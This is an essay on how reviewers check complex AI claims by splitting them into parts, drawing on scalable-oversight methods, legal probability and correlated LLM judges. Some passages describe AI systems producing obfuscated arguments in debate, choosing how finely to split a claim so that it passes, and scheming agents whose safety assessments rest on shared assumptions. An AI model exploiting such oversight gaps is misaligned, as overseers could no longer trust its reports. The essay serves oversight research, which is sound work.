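# When checking an AI's complex claims part by part misses what matters

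## What does checking an AI's claim by parts involve, and what does it assume?

Checking by parts is a way of supervising work that is too long or too specialised for one person to judge as a whole. The *root claim* is the overall conclusion that a reviewer must accept or reject. The reviewer, or the AI system that made the claim, splits it into smaller statements that support it, called *sub-claims*. People check these separately, and a *recombination rule* turns their verdicts into a verdict on the root claim. AI safety researchers call the splitting *decomposition* and count it among the methods of *scalable oversight*, by which people supervise AI work that they could not judge unaided. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes the procedure as dividing the task, and then the pieces, until a human could reliably oversee each one.

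Reviewers split an AI's claims into parts because they cannot keep up with the material AI systems produce. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, give two reasons: AI systems generate material faster than experts can evaluate it, and the people available may lack the expertise or attention to evaluate it. Even a brief answer can rest on one assumption that takes days to investigate. In their example from mathematics, OpenAI released more than 700 AI-written manuscripts, covering 372 families of problems, while mathematicians were still working through a single long one from the month before. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, describe the same problem for people who oversee AI systems, because the material they review grows longer and more complex with every model generation. Splitting a claim helps because one person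 can keep a smaller piece in mind, and different pieces can go to different specialists.

### Three ways of splitting

The proposals behind current work date from 2018 and 2023. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or securing a large computer network. In its method, *amplification*, a person with a hard question thinks of an easier sub-question, gives it to a copy of an AI model, reads the answer, and repeats this a few times before answering the original question. The model then learns to predict what the person and the copies would answer together, which makes it a better helper for the next round. To compare two designs for a city's transit system, the person might ask which is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each, and each of those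 questions splits again. To combine the answers, the person has to make value judgements, such as how much risk the city should accept. Christiano and colleagues tested the method only on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, with a hand-written program doing the splitting. They say the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can split interesting real tasks.

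*Debate* replaces the full set of sub-questions with a single disputed one. Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker human judge, and each attacks the other where it expects to find an error. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, give an example with prime numbers. Alice states how many primes lie below a billion and how many of them lie below half a billion, which fixes a count for each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of the two counts is false, and Bob points to it. Alice splits that half again, Bob points again, and after about thirty rounds they disagree about one number. The judge only has to add, subtract and test whether that number is prime. The method assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, a hypothesis that Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical matter. Later work encountered *obfuscated arguments*, which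 *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes as a major obstacle. These are dishonest arguments that one side can produce easily and the other cannot efficiently refute.

The third form splits a text into single facts. For *FActScore* (2023), Min, Krishna and colleagues had people and models break AI-written biographies into short statements with one piece of information each, then check each statement against Wikipedia. The score is the share of statements that Wikipedia supports, so 18 supported facts out of 30 give 60%. *FActScore* checks facts rather than whole sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Its definition assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a given fact, that every fact matters equally, and that facts in the source neither conflict nor overlap. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps all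 three assumptions. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they fit these assumptions reasonably well, but an argument does not fit them, because all its other statements may depend on one.

Shi and colleagues tested a version of the idea in which a model divided each task into subtasks, answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest to a human rater. The majority answer of three raters was right 64.5% of the time with this help and 62.5% without it. But on questions the model got wrong by itself, the raters' accuracy was 21.8% with the help and 36.2% without it. The comparison is observational, so the method may not fully explain the difference. On one of the eight datasets, however, the model had answered 96% of the subtasks beforehand, so the raters were mostly reading its answers.

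### An invented example

The following case is invented. A hospital's patient-record system goes down one night. An AI system investigates and reports that a software update caused the outage, because:

- (A) the outage began after the update;
- (B) the update changed the component that failed;
- (C) no other change explains the outage.

The AI system took both A and B from one server log. The log shows the update running at 02:10 and the first error at 02:14, which supports A. It also shows a change to the failed component's files at 02:10, which the report attributes to the update (B) because the update was running then. But if the log's clock is wrong, the outage may have come first, and some other job may have changed the files.

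A *claim tree* sets this out as a branching diagram, with the root claim at the top, the three sub-claims below it and the evidence at the bottom. Ought (2020), a research organisation, built such trees for an experiment on film reviews. An expert wrote a root claim about a review, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender, then added sub-claims and quotations to support them. Each judge saw only one step of the tree. Some judged how likely a sub-claim was, given its quotations, and others judged how likely the root claim was, assuming all the sub-claims were true. Checking the hospital report this way takes four judgements: one each on A, B and C, and one on the step from all three to the root claim.

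Ought combined the judgements by the *weakest-link rule*, which accepts the whole only if every step passes. FActScore instead reports the proportion of parts that pass, and in amplification a person decides case by case how to combine the judgements.

### What has to hold for the verdict to be sound

If four reviewers each check one step and all four steps pass, we still need three assumptions to conclude that the update caused the outage.

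One assumption is that each part can be judged alone. The reviewer of A sees in the log that 02:10 comes before 02:14 and passes A, because nothing in the task gives a reason to question the clock. The reviewer of C may well find a note in that night's maintenance records that the server had lost its time synchronisation, and put it aside because a wrong clock does not bring down a patient-record system. The note undermines A and B, but this reviewer is only checking C.

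*Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers by nine AI research agents and found that the unsupported numbers were mostly real values reported against the wrong experiment, metric or run. A checker that looks only for the value in the agent's files accepts almost all of them, because the error is in the link between the number and the result it should describe. Some parts also stay difficult to judge however small they are. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out that current oversight methods assume a single person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly, whereas experts in safety research will disagree about some of them. They still think splitting a task is worthwhile as long as each subtask is easier to judge than the main task.

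The sub-claims must also together establish the root claim. Even if the clock is right and A, B and C are all true, a disk may have worn out four minutes after the update. The root claim would then be false, but C would still be true, because wear is not a change that anyone made to the system. Ought's question about the root claim, which the judge answers assuming the sub-claims are true, is meant to catch this kind of gap, but it works only if the judge thinks of the disk.

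The problem also arises in formal mathematics. Celik and Al-Hashimi note that software can establish that a proof follows from an encoded statement, but a person still has to decide whether that statement is the intended problem. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) makes the general point that a passing check certifies the artefact checked, and that no procedure can decide in every case whether the artefact matches the author's claim.

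This second assumption is harmless for some claims. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, use the claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement: each session must fit the availability of its speakers and room, and no two overlapping sessions may share a speaker or a room. The claim is true exactly when every item on the list holds. If the list has 100 items and the schedule has a conflict, checking one item at random will expose it with a probability of at least 1 in 100, whatever the AI system says to defend the schedule. The assumption is also harmless in the prime-counting debate, because the two halves must add up to the total, but claims about causes seldom come with a complete list of parts to check.

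The remaining assumption is that the recombination rule fits the way the parts depend on one another. A proportion is the wrong rule for the hospital report. If only C is false, the score is 67%, yet a rival explanation may leave no support for the root claim. The weakest-link rule handles that case better, but it counts the passes on A and B separately although both depend on the same clock. Zhang and colleagues observe that methods such as FActScore provide the small checks but no rule for when enough of them have passed. Even when the parts share no source, each element of a case can be more likely than not to be true while all of them together are not, which lawyers call the *conjunction paradox*.

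### The probability terms, with numbers

To say how much the shared clock matters takes a few terms from probability theory. The numbers here are as invented as the case.

A *probability* is a number from 0 to 100% that measures how likely a statement is to be true. Suppose the clock has an 80% probability of being right. If it is right, A and B are both true. If it is wrong, the log is no evidence about A or B, and each has a 50% probability of being true, independently of the other. The probability of A is then 80% plus half of the remaining 20%, or 90%, and so is the probability of B.

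A *conditional probability* is the probability of one statement given that another is true. The probability of A given that the clock is wrong is 50%. The probability of A given that B is false is also 50%, because B can be false only if the clock is wrong.

Two statements are *independent* if learning that one is true leaves the probability of the other unchanged. A and B are not independent, because learning that B is true raises the probability of A from 90% to about 94% (B is true in 90% of cases and both are true in 85%, and 85/90 ≈ 0.94). The probability that two statements are both true equals the product of their probabilities if and only if they are independent.

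| Outcome | A and B from one log | A and B independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both true | 85% | 81% |
| Exactly one true | 10% | 18% |
| Both false | 5% | 1% |

The dependence makes it somewhat more likely that both sub-claims are true, so it does not always count against a report. But it weakens B as a backup for A. A reviewer who assumes the sources are independent would expect both to fail in one case out of a hundred, when they actually fail together in five.

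*Conditional independence* is independence that holds once some third fact is known. Given that the clock is wrong, A has a probability of 50% whether B is true or false. A and B depend on each other only through the clock, so a reviewer who first determines whether the clock is wrong can then judge them separately. Bayesian networks represent such relationships using diagrams of variables and arrows, with probability tables.

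The last term, *likelihood ratio*, measures the strength of evidence by how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the log would show the update before the outage in 90% of cases where the update was to blame and in 30% of cases where it was not. The ratio is 3. The odds on the claim after the evidence are the odds before it times the likelihood ratio (Mortera and Dawid, 2008, *Probability and evidence*). Even odds therefore become 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. A second item of the same strength from an unrelated source brings the odds to 9 to 1, or 90%. If the second item merely repeats the first reading of the same log, its ratio, given the first, is 1, so the odds stay at 3 to 1 and multiplying by 3 again would give 90% instead of the correct 75%.

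### Why courts and forensic laboratories are worth consulting

Courts have long faced this task. Jurors must reach one verdict from many items of evidence, some from experts whose work they could not reproduce. Mortera and Dawid report that forensic experts are often instructed to state a likelihood ratio and leave the court to combine it with the other evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) traces the use of probability theory on trial evidence back to Bernoulli in 1713 and adds that it remains a minority view among legal scholars. Legal scholarship can therefore supply both methods for combining probabilities and objections to those methods.

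It also has a well-documented failure. An English jury convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two infant sons after a medical witness took an estimate of how often sudden infant death strikes families like hers and squared it, which gave 1 in 73 million for two such deaths. The Royal Statistical Society (2001) protested in a public statement, and a letter from the Royal Statistical Society (2002) called the calculation invalid because squaring works only if such deaths occur independently within a family. Brothers share genes and a home, so their deaths may not be independent. The mathematics magazine Plus put the chance of a first such death at 1 in 1,303 and of a second in the same family at roughly 1 in 100, or about 1 in 130,000 for both. Part of the gap between this estimate and 1 in 73 million comes from the different starting figure. Squaring 1 in 1,303 would give 1 in 1.7 million,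 so the assumption of independence alone accounts for a factor of about 13. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2003.

Cases like these drew the Royal Statistical Society into legal work, as described in *Statistics and Probability for Advocates* (2019), its guide with the Inns of Court College of Advocacy. That guide is one of four for legal practitioners on the Society's *Statistical guides* page. *Fundamentals of Probability and Statistical Evidence in Criminal Proceedings*, by Aitken, Roberts and Jackson, is written for judges, lawyers and forensic scientists together.

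Courts' experience applies better to the structure of evidence than to its source. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch, and that AI agents produce far more material for each assessment. A court dealing with one log and one witness has little practice with either problem.

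## If every part is probably true, is the whole probably true?

The whole can be improbable even when every part is probable, and legal scholars have argued about the consequences for half a century. In a civil claim over a car accident, for example, the plaintiff might have to show two things, which lawyers call *elements*: that the defendant drove carelessly and that the careless driving injured her. She has to prove her case as "more likely than not", which lawyers usually read as a probability above 0.5. If the evidence gives each element a probability of 0.6 and the two are independent, each element meets the standard, but the probability that both are true is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the claim as a whole is probably false. With three independent elements at 0.6, the probability of the whole falls to 0.216.

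This is the conjunction paradox, and it arises because courts seem to accept two rules at once. Under the *each-element rule*, the plaintiff wins if she proves every element to the standard. Under the *whole-claim rule*, she wins only if her entire claim meets it. With two independent elements at 0.6 each, the rules give opposite verdicts. Schwartz and Sober (2017), in *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings*, credit the law professor Laurence Tribe with the earliest statement of the problem, in 1971, but the debate grew rapidly with the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's book *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). The same problem arises in criminal cases, where the standard is higher. If "beyond reasonable doubt" means 0.9, three independent elements at exactly 0.9 have a joint probability of only 0.73.

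A reviewer who applies the weakest-link rule to an AI's claim tree is following the each-element rule. A pass seldom means that a sub-claim is certain. If it means "probably right", the root claim can be probably wrong even when every sub-claim passes.

### How dependence changes the product

Multiplying 0.6 by 0.6 is correct only for independent elements. The general rule is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

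If A has a probability of 0.6 and B has a probability of 0.8 when A is true, the probability of the whole is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so it is less likely than not. If B's probability when A is true is 0.9 instead, the whole has a probability of 0.54 and is more likely than not. B's overall probability can be 0.6 in both cases, so a reviewer who looks at A and B separately cannot tell whether the whole is probably true.

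Schwartz and Sober argue that the elements of a legal claim usually support one another. A driver cannot breach a duty of care that he does not owe, so given the breach, the duty is practically certain. Careless driving also makes an injury more probable. If fault has a probability of 0.95 given causation, then a probability of about 0.53 for causation is enough to bring the whole claim above 0.5. They suspect that other scholars confused logical independence with probabilistic independence. "It is raining" and "you are carrying an umbrella" are logically independent, because all four combinations are possible, but they are probabilistically dependent if you follow the weather forecast. Schwartz and Sober find exceptions, such as the offence of possessing a gun as a convicted felon, where the possession and the earlier conviction seem unrelated.

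Dependence of this kind narrows the gap between the parts and the whole, but the whole can never be more probable than its least probable part. Dependence can also widen the gap. For example, an AI might report that the patients in a drug trial took the full dose and that none of them had side effects. If they did take the full dose, it is less likely that none of them had side effects. If each statement alone has a probability of 0.6, but the second drops to 0.4 given the first, the probability that both are true is 0.24, compared with 0.36 if they were independent.

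The number of parts also depends partly on wording. Textbooks divide negligence into two, three or four elements, and the evidence is the same each time. Schwartz and Sober quote the legal scholar Richard Friedman's point that redividing a claim cannot change the probability of the whole. But each part tends to become more probable as the parts get smaller. This is a problem for any rule that accepts a claim once all its parts pass. A claim with a probability of about 0.35 can consist of ten independent statements at 0.9 each, and a fairly strict reviewer would pass all ten. Whoever chooses how finely to split the claim, which may be the AI system itself, therefore has some control over whether it is accepted.

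### When nobody knows how the parts depend on one another

Reviewers of an AI's argument will rarely know the conditional probabilities. They can still put limits on the whole. For n parts, its probability lies between

max(0, sum of the parts' probabilities − (n − 1))

and the probability of the least probable part.

The lower limit comes from adding up the chances of failure. If each of 20 steps has a 0.99 probability of being right, each has a 0.01 probability of failing. The probability that at least one fails is at most 20 × 0.01 = 0.20, and it reaches 0.20 only if no two steps ever fail together. So the whole has a probability of at least 0.80. The upper limit is 0.99, the same as for a single step, and it applies when the steps are either all right or all wrong.

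| Parts | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 at 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 3 at 0.6 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| 20 at 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| 100 at 0.99 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.99 |

The limits are still informative with 20 steps but almost useless with 100, even though each step is as safe as before. A lottery shows how the probability of the whole can be zero. If there are 100 tickets and one must win, each ticket has a 0.99 probability of losing, but they can't all lose. Similarly, if a tightly reasoned argument has a false conclusion, at least one of its steps must be wrong, however safe each one looks.

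The figure that assumes independence is close to the worst case for 20 steps but 0.37 above it for 100 steps. It is often the only figure people calculate, but it isn't a reliably cautious estimate.

### Judging each step on the supposition that the earlier ones hold

Multiplication gives the exact answer, whatever the dependence, if each reviewer judges a step on the supposition that all the earlier steps are true. For three steps,

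P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

The sub-claims can be judged in any order, but the reviewers must all use the same one. Schwartz and Sober use a claim of excessive force by a police officer, with the elements of unreasonable force, causation and damages. These can be arranged in six orders, and all six give the same product. In the invented hospital report, the sub-claims A (the outage began after the update) and B (the update changed the component that failed) each had a probability of 0.90, and the probability that both were true was 0.85. If one reviewer judges A alone and another judges B given A, they answer 0.90 and about 0.94, and the product is the correct 0.85. If both judge their sub-claims alone, the product is 0.81. If each assumes that the other's sub-claim is true, the product is 0.89.

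Besides B and the evidence for it, the reviewer of B therefore needs to know which claims come earlier in the order and what they rest on. Unless she knows that A and B come from the same server log, she can't see why A being true should make B more likely. She also has to know to give a probability instead of a pass, and to take the earlier claims as true for this one question even if she doubts them, because the reviewer of A has already counted the doubts about A.

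Ought's film-review experiment used this kind of supposition only for the root claim, so the product of its judges' answers would be exact only if the sub-claims were independent.

A plaintiff's claim fails if any of its elements is false, but an AI's root claim may be true even if a sub-claim offered in support of it is false. The product of the probabilities, including that of the step from the sub-claims to the root claim, is the probability that the whole argument holds. The root claim is at least that probable, and may be more so.

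### Replacing ordinary probability

Cohen responded to the paradox by giving up ordinary probability for trials. He argued that it describes how often repeated events occur, while a court has to reconstruct a single past event. In his alternative, which he named "Baconian" after Francis Bacon, a conjunction is as well supported as its weakest part, so a claim meets the standard of proof whenever all its elements do.

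Cohen's best argument concerns thin evidence. Suppose all we have is a rumour that the defendant spent the night of the crime in a bar. The rumour makes it only slightly probable that he was there. In ordinary probability, the chances that he was and wasn't there must add up to 1, so it seems highly probable that he was somewhere else, even though we have no evidence of that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard reply, which is to measure the strength of evidence by its likelihood ratio. A rumour with a ratio barely above 1 weakly supports his presence and hardly counts against it. As for single events, most defenders of probability in court treat the numbers as degrees of belief based on evidence, which people can hold about something that happened once. Schwartz and Sober report that Cohen's system never won general acceptance, though his criticism of ordinary probability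 was influential.

If Cohen is right, it is sound to accept an AI's claim once all its parts pass, as long as a part passes only when the evidence for it is thorough. But someone who relies on the claim also wants to know how often claims whose parts all pass turn out to be false, and grading the evidence for thoroughness doesn't measure that.

The statistician Philip Dawid tried to avoid the paradox using ordinary probability, by asking how strongly the evidence supports a claim instead of how probable the claim is. By a suitable measure, several independent testimonies together give more support than any one of them. In response, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the philosopher Rafal Urbaniak, who showed that the likelihood ratio for a conjunction can be lower than the ratios for its parts. Measuring support instead of probability therefore does not guarantee that the whole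 meets a standard that each part meets.

The legal scholar Kevin Clermont has developed Cohen's line of argument furthest. Clermont (2023), in *Beliefs and Probabilities*, observes that an 80% probability based on airtight evidence feels very different from 80% based on scraps of evidence. He represents the difference with *belief functions*, which divide belief into three amounts: belief in a statement, belief in its negation, and belief left uncommitted because the evidence is incomplete. For example, a person may have a belief of 0.4 that Dave was the culprit and 0.1 that he wasn't, leaving 0.5 uncommitted. Before any evidence comes in, all belief is uncommitted. *Common Sense on Standards of Proof* explains that the civil standard then requires comparing belief with disbelief instead of asking whether a probability exceeds 0.5.

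Under this system, belief in a conjunction equals the lowest belief in any part, and on Clermont's account a chain of inferences is exactly as strong as its weakest link. He defends this *minimum rule* on the grounds that converting such beliefs into odds means dividing the uncommitted share between true and false, although the evidence favours neither. The share assigned to "false" then lowers the product.

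Schwartz and Sober think the rule seems plausible because of rounding. In one of Clermont's examples, from an earlier article, Tom is 60% likely to be the perpetrator and the perpetrator is 70% at fault, and the rule gives 60% for Tom's fault. They reply that this treats 70% fault as settled. Once that factor counts as 1, ordinary multiplication also gives 60%. They allow that Clermont's approach may suit vague concepts. That could matter for sub-claims such as "the summary is fair", which can be true to a degree.

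Clermont himself raises the more serious difficulty. He grants that ten independent propositions at 90% each leave a 65% chance that at least one is wrong, and that a book of a thousand propositions would probably contain an error. In his view, the book's author may believe the whole book and still sensibly bet that it contains a mistake. He adds that the number of propositions is itself evidence of error, and can make disbelief in the whole stronger than belief. Applied to an AI's argument, the minimum rule would accept a hundred steps on the strength of the weakest, unless someone also treated the number of steps as evidence of error. Relying on an AI's report is closer to placing a bet than to publishing a book. If the hospital removes the update and the update was not to blame, the records stay offline, whatever kind of uncertainty the reviewers had.

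### Comparing the claim with its rivals

Other scholars keep ordinary probability but drop the fixed threshold. In *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, Cheng (2013) treats wrongly finding for the plaintiff in a civil trial as just as bad as wrongly finding for the defendant. To keep the expected harm from mistakes low, a court should therefore find for the party whose story is more probable. This rule amounts to a 0.5 threshold only if the defendant's story is simply that the plaintiff's is false.

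In Cheng's example, the plaintiff says that the defendant was speeding and that the crash injured her neck. The defendant can win in three ways: he was speeding but the injury is older, he was not speeding but the crash did cause the injury, or he was not speeding and the injury is older. If the two elements are independent and each has a probability of 0.6, the plaintiff's story has a probability of 0.36, which is higher than that of any alternative (0.24, 0.24 and 0.16). If her whole story had to pass a fixed threshold of 0.5 instead, she would have to prove each element to about 0.71.

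The obvious objection is that the defence's three alternatives add up to 0.64. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Urbaniak with pointing out that Cheng compares the plaintiff's story with each alternative separately, never with all three together. Cheng replies that the jury's legal task is to arrive at an account of what happened. A defendant may combine possibilities within an element, such as every speed below the limit, but may not argue that one element or the other is false without saying which.

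Cheng also presents the result as entirely general, but the calculation assumes the elements are independent. Suppose instead that each of two elements has a probability of 0.6 and at least one of them must be true. Then there is a 0.2 probability that both are true, a 0.4 probability that only the first is true, and a 0.4 probability that only the second is. Both elements pass, but the plaintiff's story, which requires both, is half as probable as either rival.

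The ratio test is very lenient for long arguments. If an argument has 100 independent steps, each with a 0.99 probability of being true, the probability that all of them hold is 0.37, and the probability that one particular step fails while the rest hold is about 0.004. The AI's claim is 99 times as probable as each such alternative, yet the argument has a 63% chance of containing an error. A civil court has some excuse for this leniency because it must find for one side or the other. The reviewer of an AI's report can withhold acceptance, and has little reason to care which of the hundred steps was wrong.

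Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo go further and compare whole explanations without requiring numbers. In their theory, *relative plausibility*, jurors first choose the best explanation of all the evidence, judging explanations by qualities such as coherence, simplicity and how much of the evidence they cover. Jurors then check whether the chosen explanation contains the elements of the claim. The theory's great strength is that it resembles what jurors do. Hastie's research with Nancy Pennington found that jurors organise evidence into stories. In *The case for relative plausibility theory* (2019), Hastie considers the theory a mostly valid description of how jurors reason, but a less satisfying account of how they ought to reason.

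Judges sometimes compare explanations by assigning them probabilities. Hunt and Mostyn (2019) describe a case that Mostyn tried in 2014, about whether a mother had turned off the oxygen supply to her seriously ill daughter. The parties agreed that there were only three possible scenarios, one of which was that nobody had turned it off and a nurse was mistaken. Mostyn gave each scenario a probability, and the three added up to 1.

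Schwartz and Sober focus their objection on investigations with no closed list of possible explanations, which is most of them. If a plaintiff's explanation has a probability of 0.36 and wins because the defendant's has 0.35, nearly 0.3 of the probability belongs to explanations that neither side has offered. Defendants also often win without offering an explanation. In a claim that a drug caused a stroke, the defence may argue only that the plaintiff's experts used unreliable methods, and the jury may agree. Allen and Pardo can let jurors consider explanations that nobody presented, but as jurors add more of them, the comparison turns back into a test of whether the plaintiff's claim is more probable than not.

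The dispute continued in a journal symposium. Wittlin, in *Common problems of plausibility and probabilism*, argues that the conjunction problem affects both theories but does not seriously threaten the accuracy of either. Nance (2019), in *The limitations of relative plausibility theory*, finds the theory incomplete as a description and flawed as an interpretation of the law. Pardo and Allen (2018), in *Relative Plausibility and its Critics*, maintain that none of their critics' alternatives explains legal proof better than relative plausibility does.

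Under relative plausibility, a reviewer of an AI's claim would reverse the usual order, starting with the root claim and its rivals, such as a faulty update, a worn disk or some other job on the server, and then turning to the sub-claims. Even if every sub-claim passed, that would not establish the root claim, because a rival might explain the same log better. Finding the rivals is difficult. A defendant has a strong incentive to propose them, but an AI's report gives one explanation, and its reviewer may not know enough to think of another.

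### Treating the parts as a check on the whole

Dale Nance proposed the simplest answer in a short 1986 essay, and Schwartz and Sober develop it. The paradox arises only if proving every element is *sufficient* for the plaintiff to win. If it is only *necessary*, the each-element rule and the whole-claim rule no longer conflict. The plaintiff must prove every element, and her claim as a whole must also be more likely than not.

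Schwartz and Sober call the element-by-element findings an *entailment check*. "He arrived at the airport on time" entails "he arrived at the airport", so it cannot be more probable. In the same way, a story of negligence cannot be more probable than the breach of duty it contains. If the probability of the breach is below 0.5, so is the probability of the story, and the jury can stop there without multiplying probabilities. If every element is above 0.5, the whole story may still be below it. The list of elements also ensures that the plaintiff's story includes everything the law requires.

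To find out whether American law fits their view, they surveyed model jury instructions from 55 jurisdictions, 47 sets for civil cases and 45 for criminal ones. Only 11 of the civil sets and 15 of the criminal sets direct the jury to find for the plaintiff or prosecution once each element separately meets the standard of proof. In the District of Columbia, for instance, a jury that finds each element of negligence more likely than not must find for the plaintiff. The other 66 sets avoid the paradox, and 58 of them are consistent with an entailment check. Oddly, the problem is more common in criminal cases, where a wrong verdict does more harm.

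The count depends on how one reads words like "each" and "all." Schwartz and Sober took "each" and "every" to mean one at a time, and "all" to mean all together. Allen and Sarah Jehl had earlier read such instructions as clearly reproducing the paradox. The survey covers what judges tell juries, which may differ from what juries do. Schwartz and Sober knew of no study showing that juries find for plaintiffs whose claims are improbable as a whole.

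They acknowledge a common practice that doesn't fit their reading well. Some courts give the jury a *special verdict form* that asks whether the defendant was negligent, whether the negligence helped cause the harm, and how large the damages are. A "no" to either of the first two questions ends the case, and if the jury answers "yes" to both, the plaintiff wins. Jurors who still doubt the story as a whole can't record that on the form, except by awarding no money. An AI review has the same design if it asks people for a verdict on each sub-claim and accepts the root claim when all of them pass.

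Critics of the necessary-but-not-sufficient view usually complain that it is hard on plaintiffs. To win on four independent elements, a plaintiff would need to prove each to a probability of about 0.84. Schwartz and Sober dismiss this complaint as a mistaken intuition about arithmetic, and also note that dependence between the elements lowers the figure. *Conjunction and Aggregation* (Levmore, 2001) suggests that juries may already have a safeguard. If a verdict needs a unanimous or near-unanimous jury, the typical juror is more confident than the last one to be persuaded, so the voting rule can stand in for multiplying the probabilities. Similarly, requiring several reviewers to pass each step of an AI's argument could make a pass mean more than "probably right", though less so if they all rely on the same faulty log.

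The necessary-but-not-sufficient view is the most convincing of the legal answers because it needs neither a new kind of probability nor a restriction on which rivals count. Its drawback for reviewing AI work is that someone still has to judge the whole claim. Jurors can do that, at least roughly, because they hear the entire case, whereas reviewers split an AI's claim into parts because nobody could judge it whole.

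Arithmetic can partly substitute for checking the whole. Reviewers can judge the steps in order, each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, and multiply the probabilities. Or they can decide how much risk of error to accept for the whole and divide it among the steps. With 100 steps, a probability of 0.995 for each guarantees at least 0.5 for the whole, however the steps depend on one another. If the steps were independent, about 0.993 each would be enough, so not knowing the dependence raises the requirement only slightly. But guaranteeing 0.95 for the whole requires 0.9995 per step, and a reviewer reading a single step probably could not tell 0.9995 from 0.99.

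## What happens when the parts share a source or an assumption?

Some claims are true only if all their parts are true. Others rest on several items of evidence, each of which would give some support to the same conclusion on its own. A reviewer can multiply the likelihood ratios of these items only if the items are conditionally independent given whether the claim is true. Items with linked errors or sources, such as two readings of the same server log, are *dependent evidence*.

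### Four kinds of dependence

*The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) lists three ways that two doctors' matching diagnoses of a patient might be linked. The doctors may have read the same test results, they may have similar training, or one may have told the other her opinion. Any of these could make the doctors agree unusually often, so a record of their agreement can't show which one applies. Each has a different remedy: a new test, a doctor trained elsewhere, or a doctor who has not spoken to the first. A fourth possible link is a shared assumption, such as that the disease always shows up in the blood.

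The effect of a shared source is the easiest to calculate. *Shared Evidence* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2019) gives an example in which a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease. A cell sample contains a certain biomarker in 90% of people with the disease and 10% of people without it, and laboratory technicians correctly report whether it is present 80% of the time. One positive report raises the probability of disease to 74%. A second raises it to 89% if the second technician examined a different sample, but only to 85% if both examined the same one. Repeating the test on the same sample guards against a technician's error but not against a misleading sample, so the probability of disease cannot go above 90% however many technicians examine it.

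Shared training matters most when AI models check the work of other AI models. Developers often ask several models to judge an answer and treat their agreement as strong evidence. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far such judges make the same mistakes, using pairs of answers for which the better one was already known. They converted the result into an effective number of independent judges,

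n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err together. Hossain and colleagues' main panel had ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each. Its correlation was 0.21, which makes the ten judges worth about 3.5 independent ones.

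More capable judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but their correlation was 0.56, so their votes contained only as much independent information as 1.4 judges would provide. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using different companies' models didn't help, since the correlation between frontier models from different providers was 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six frontier models doubled the effective number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok, so a panel needs accurate judges as well as independent information.

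*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar pattern in slightly older models. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, and the majority view of 100 human annotators counted as the correct answer. The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if they were independent. Adding more judges that are as correlated as these could never raise the effective number above 1/ρ, which is about 2.6 here. Some of the "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, since the annotators often disagreed. But difficult items explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall, and Kohli also found about two effective votes when models chose the better of two answers.

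### Ten papers and one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues describe a larger version of this problem. In the plan they examine, AI agents research whether the next, more capable agent is safe, and people or agents combine the findings into an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the new agent is not *scheming* (covertly pursuing a goal of its own). The assessment can be wrong because individual papers contain unnoticed errors. It can also be wrong because whoever combines the papers misjudges how their uncertainties are related, even if every paper is correct and its stated uncertainty is accurate.

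One example is a set of ten papers, each with evidence that the next agent is not scheming. If the papers were independent evidence, together they would make scheming very unlikely. But all ten may assume the same theory of AI behaviour when interpreting their results. If that theory is wrong, all ten may be misleading at once, and the true probability of scheming is much higher.

Bowkis and colleagues give no figures, so the ones here are invented. If the system is safe, each paper reports "safe" with probability 0.9. If it is unsafe, each paper still reports "safe" with probability 0.3 when the shared assumption holds, and 0.9 when it fails, because the methods then cannot distinguish unsafe systems from safe ones. The assumption holds with probability 0.8, whether or not the system is safe, and the papers have no other connection.

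For a single paper, the probability of a "safe" report on an unsafe system is

0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42,

so the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.42, or about 2.1. This figure is correct, and it already allows for the possibility that the assumption fails. A reviewer who checks the papers one at a time will find nothing wrong with any of them. If she then multiplies the ten ratios, she gets about 2,000, which turns even odds into a 99.95% probability that the system is safe.

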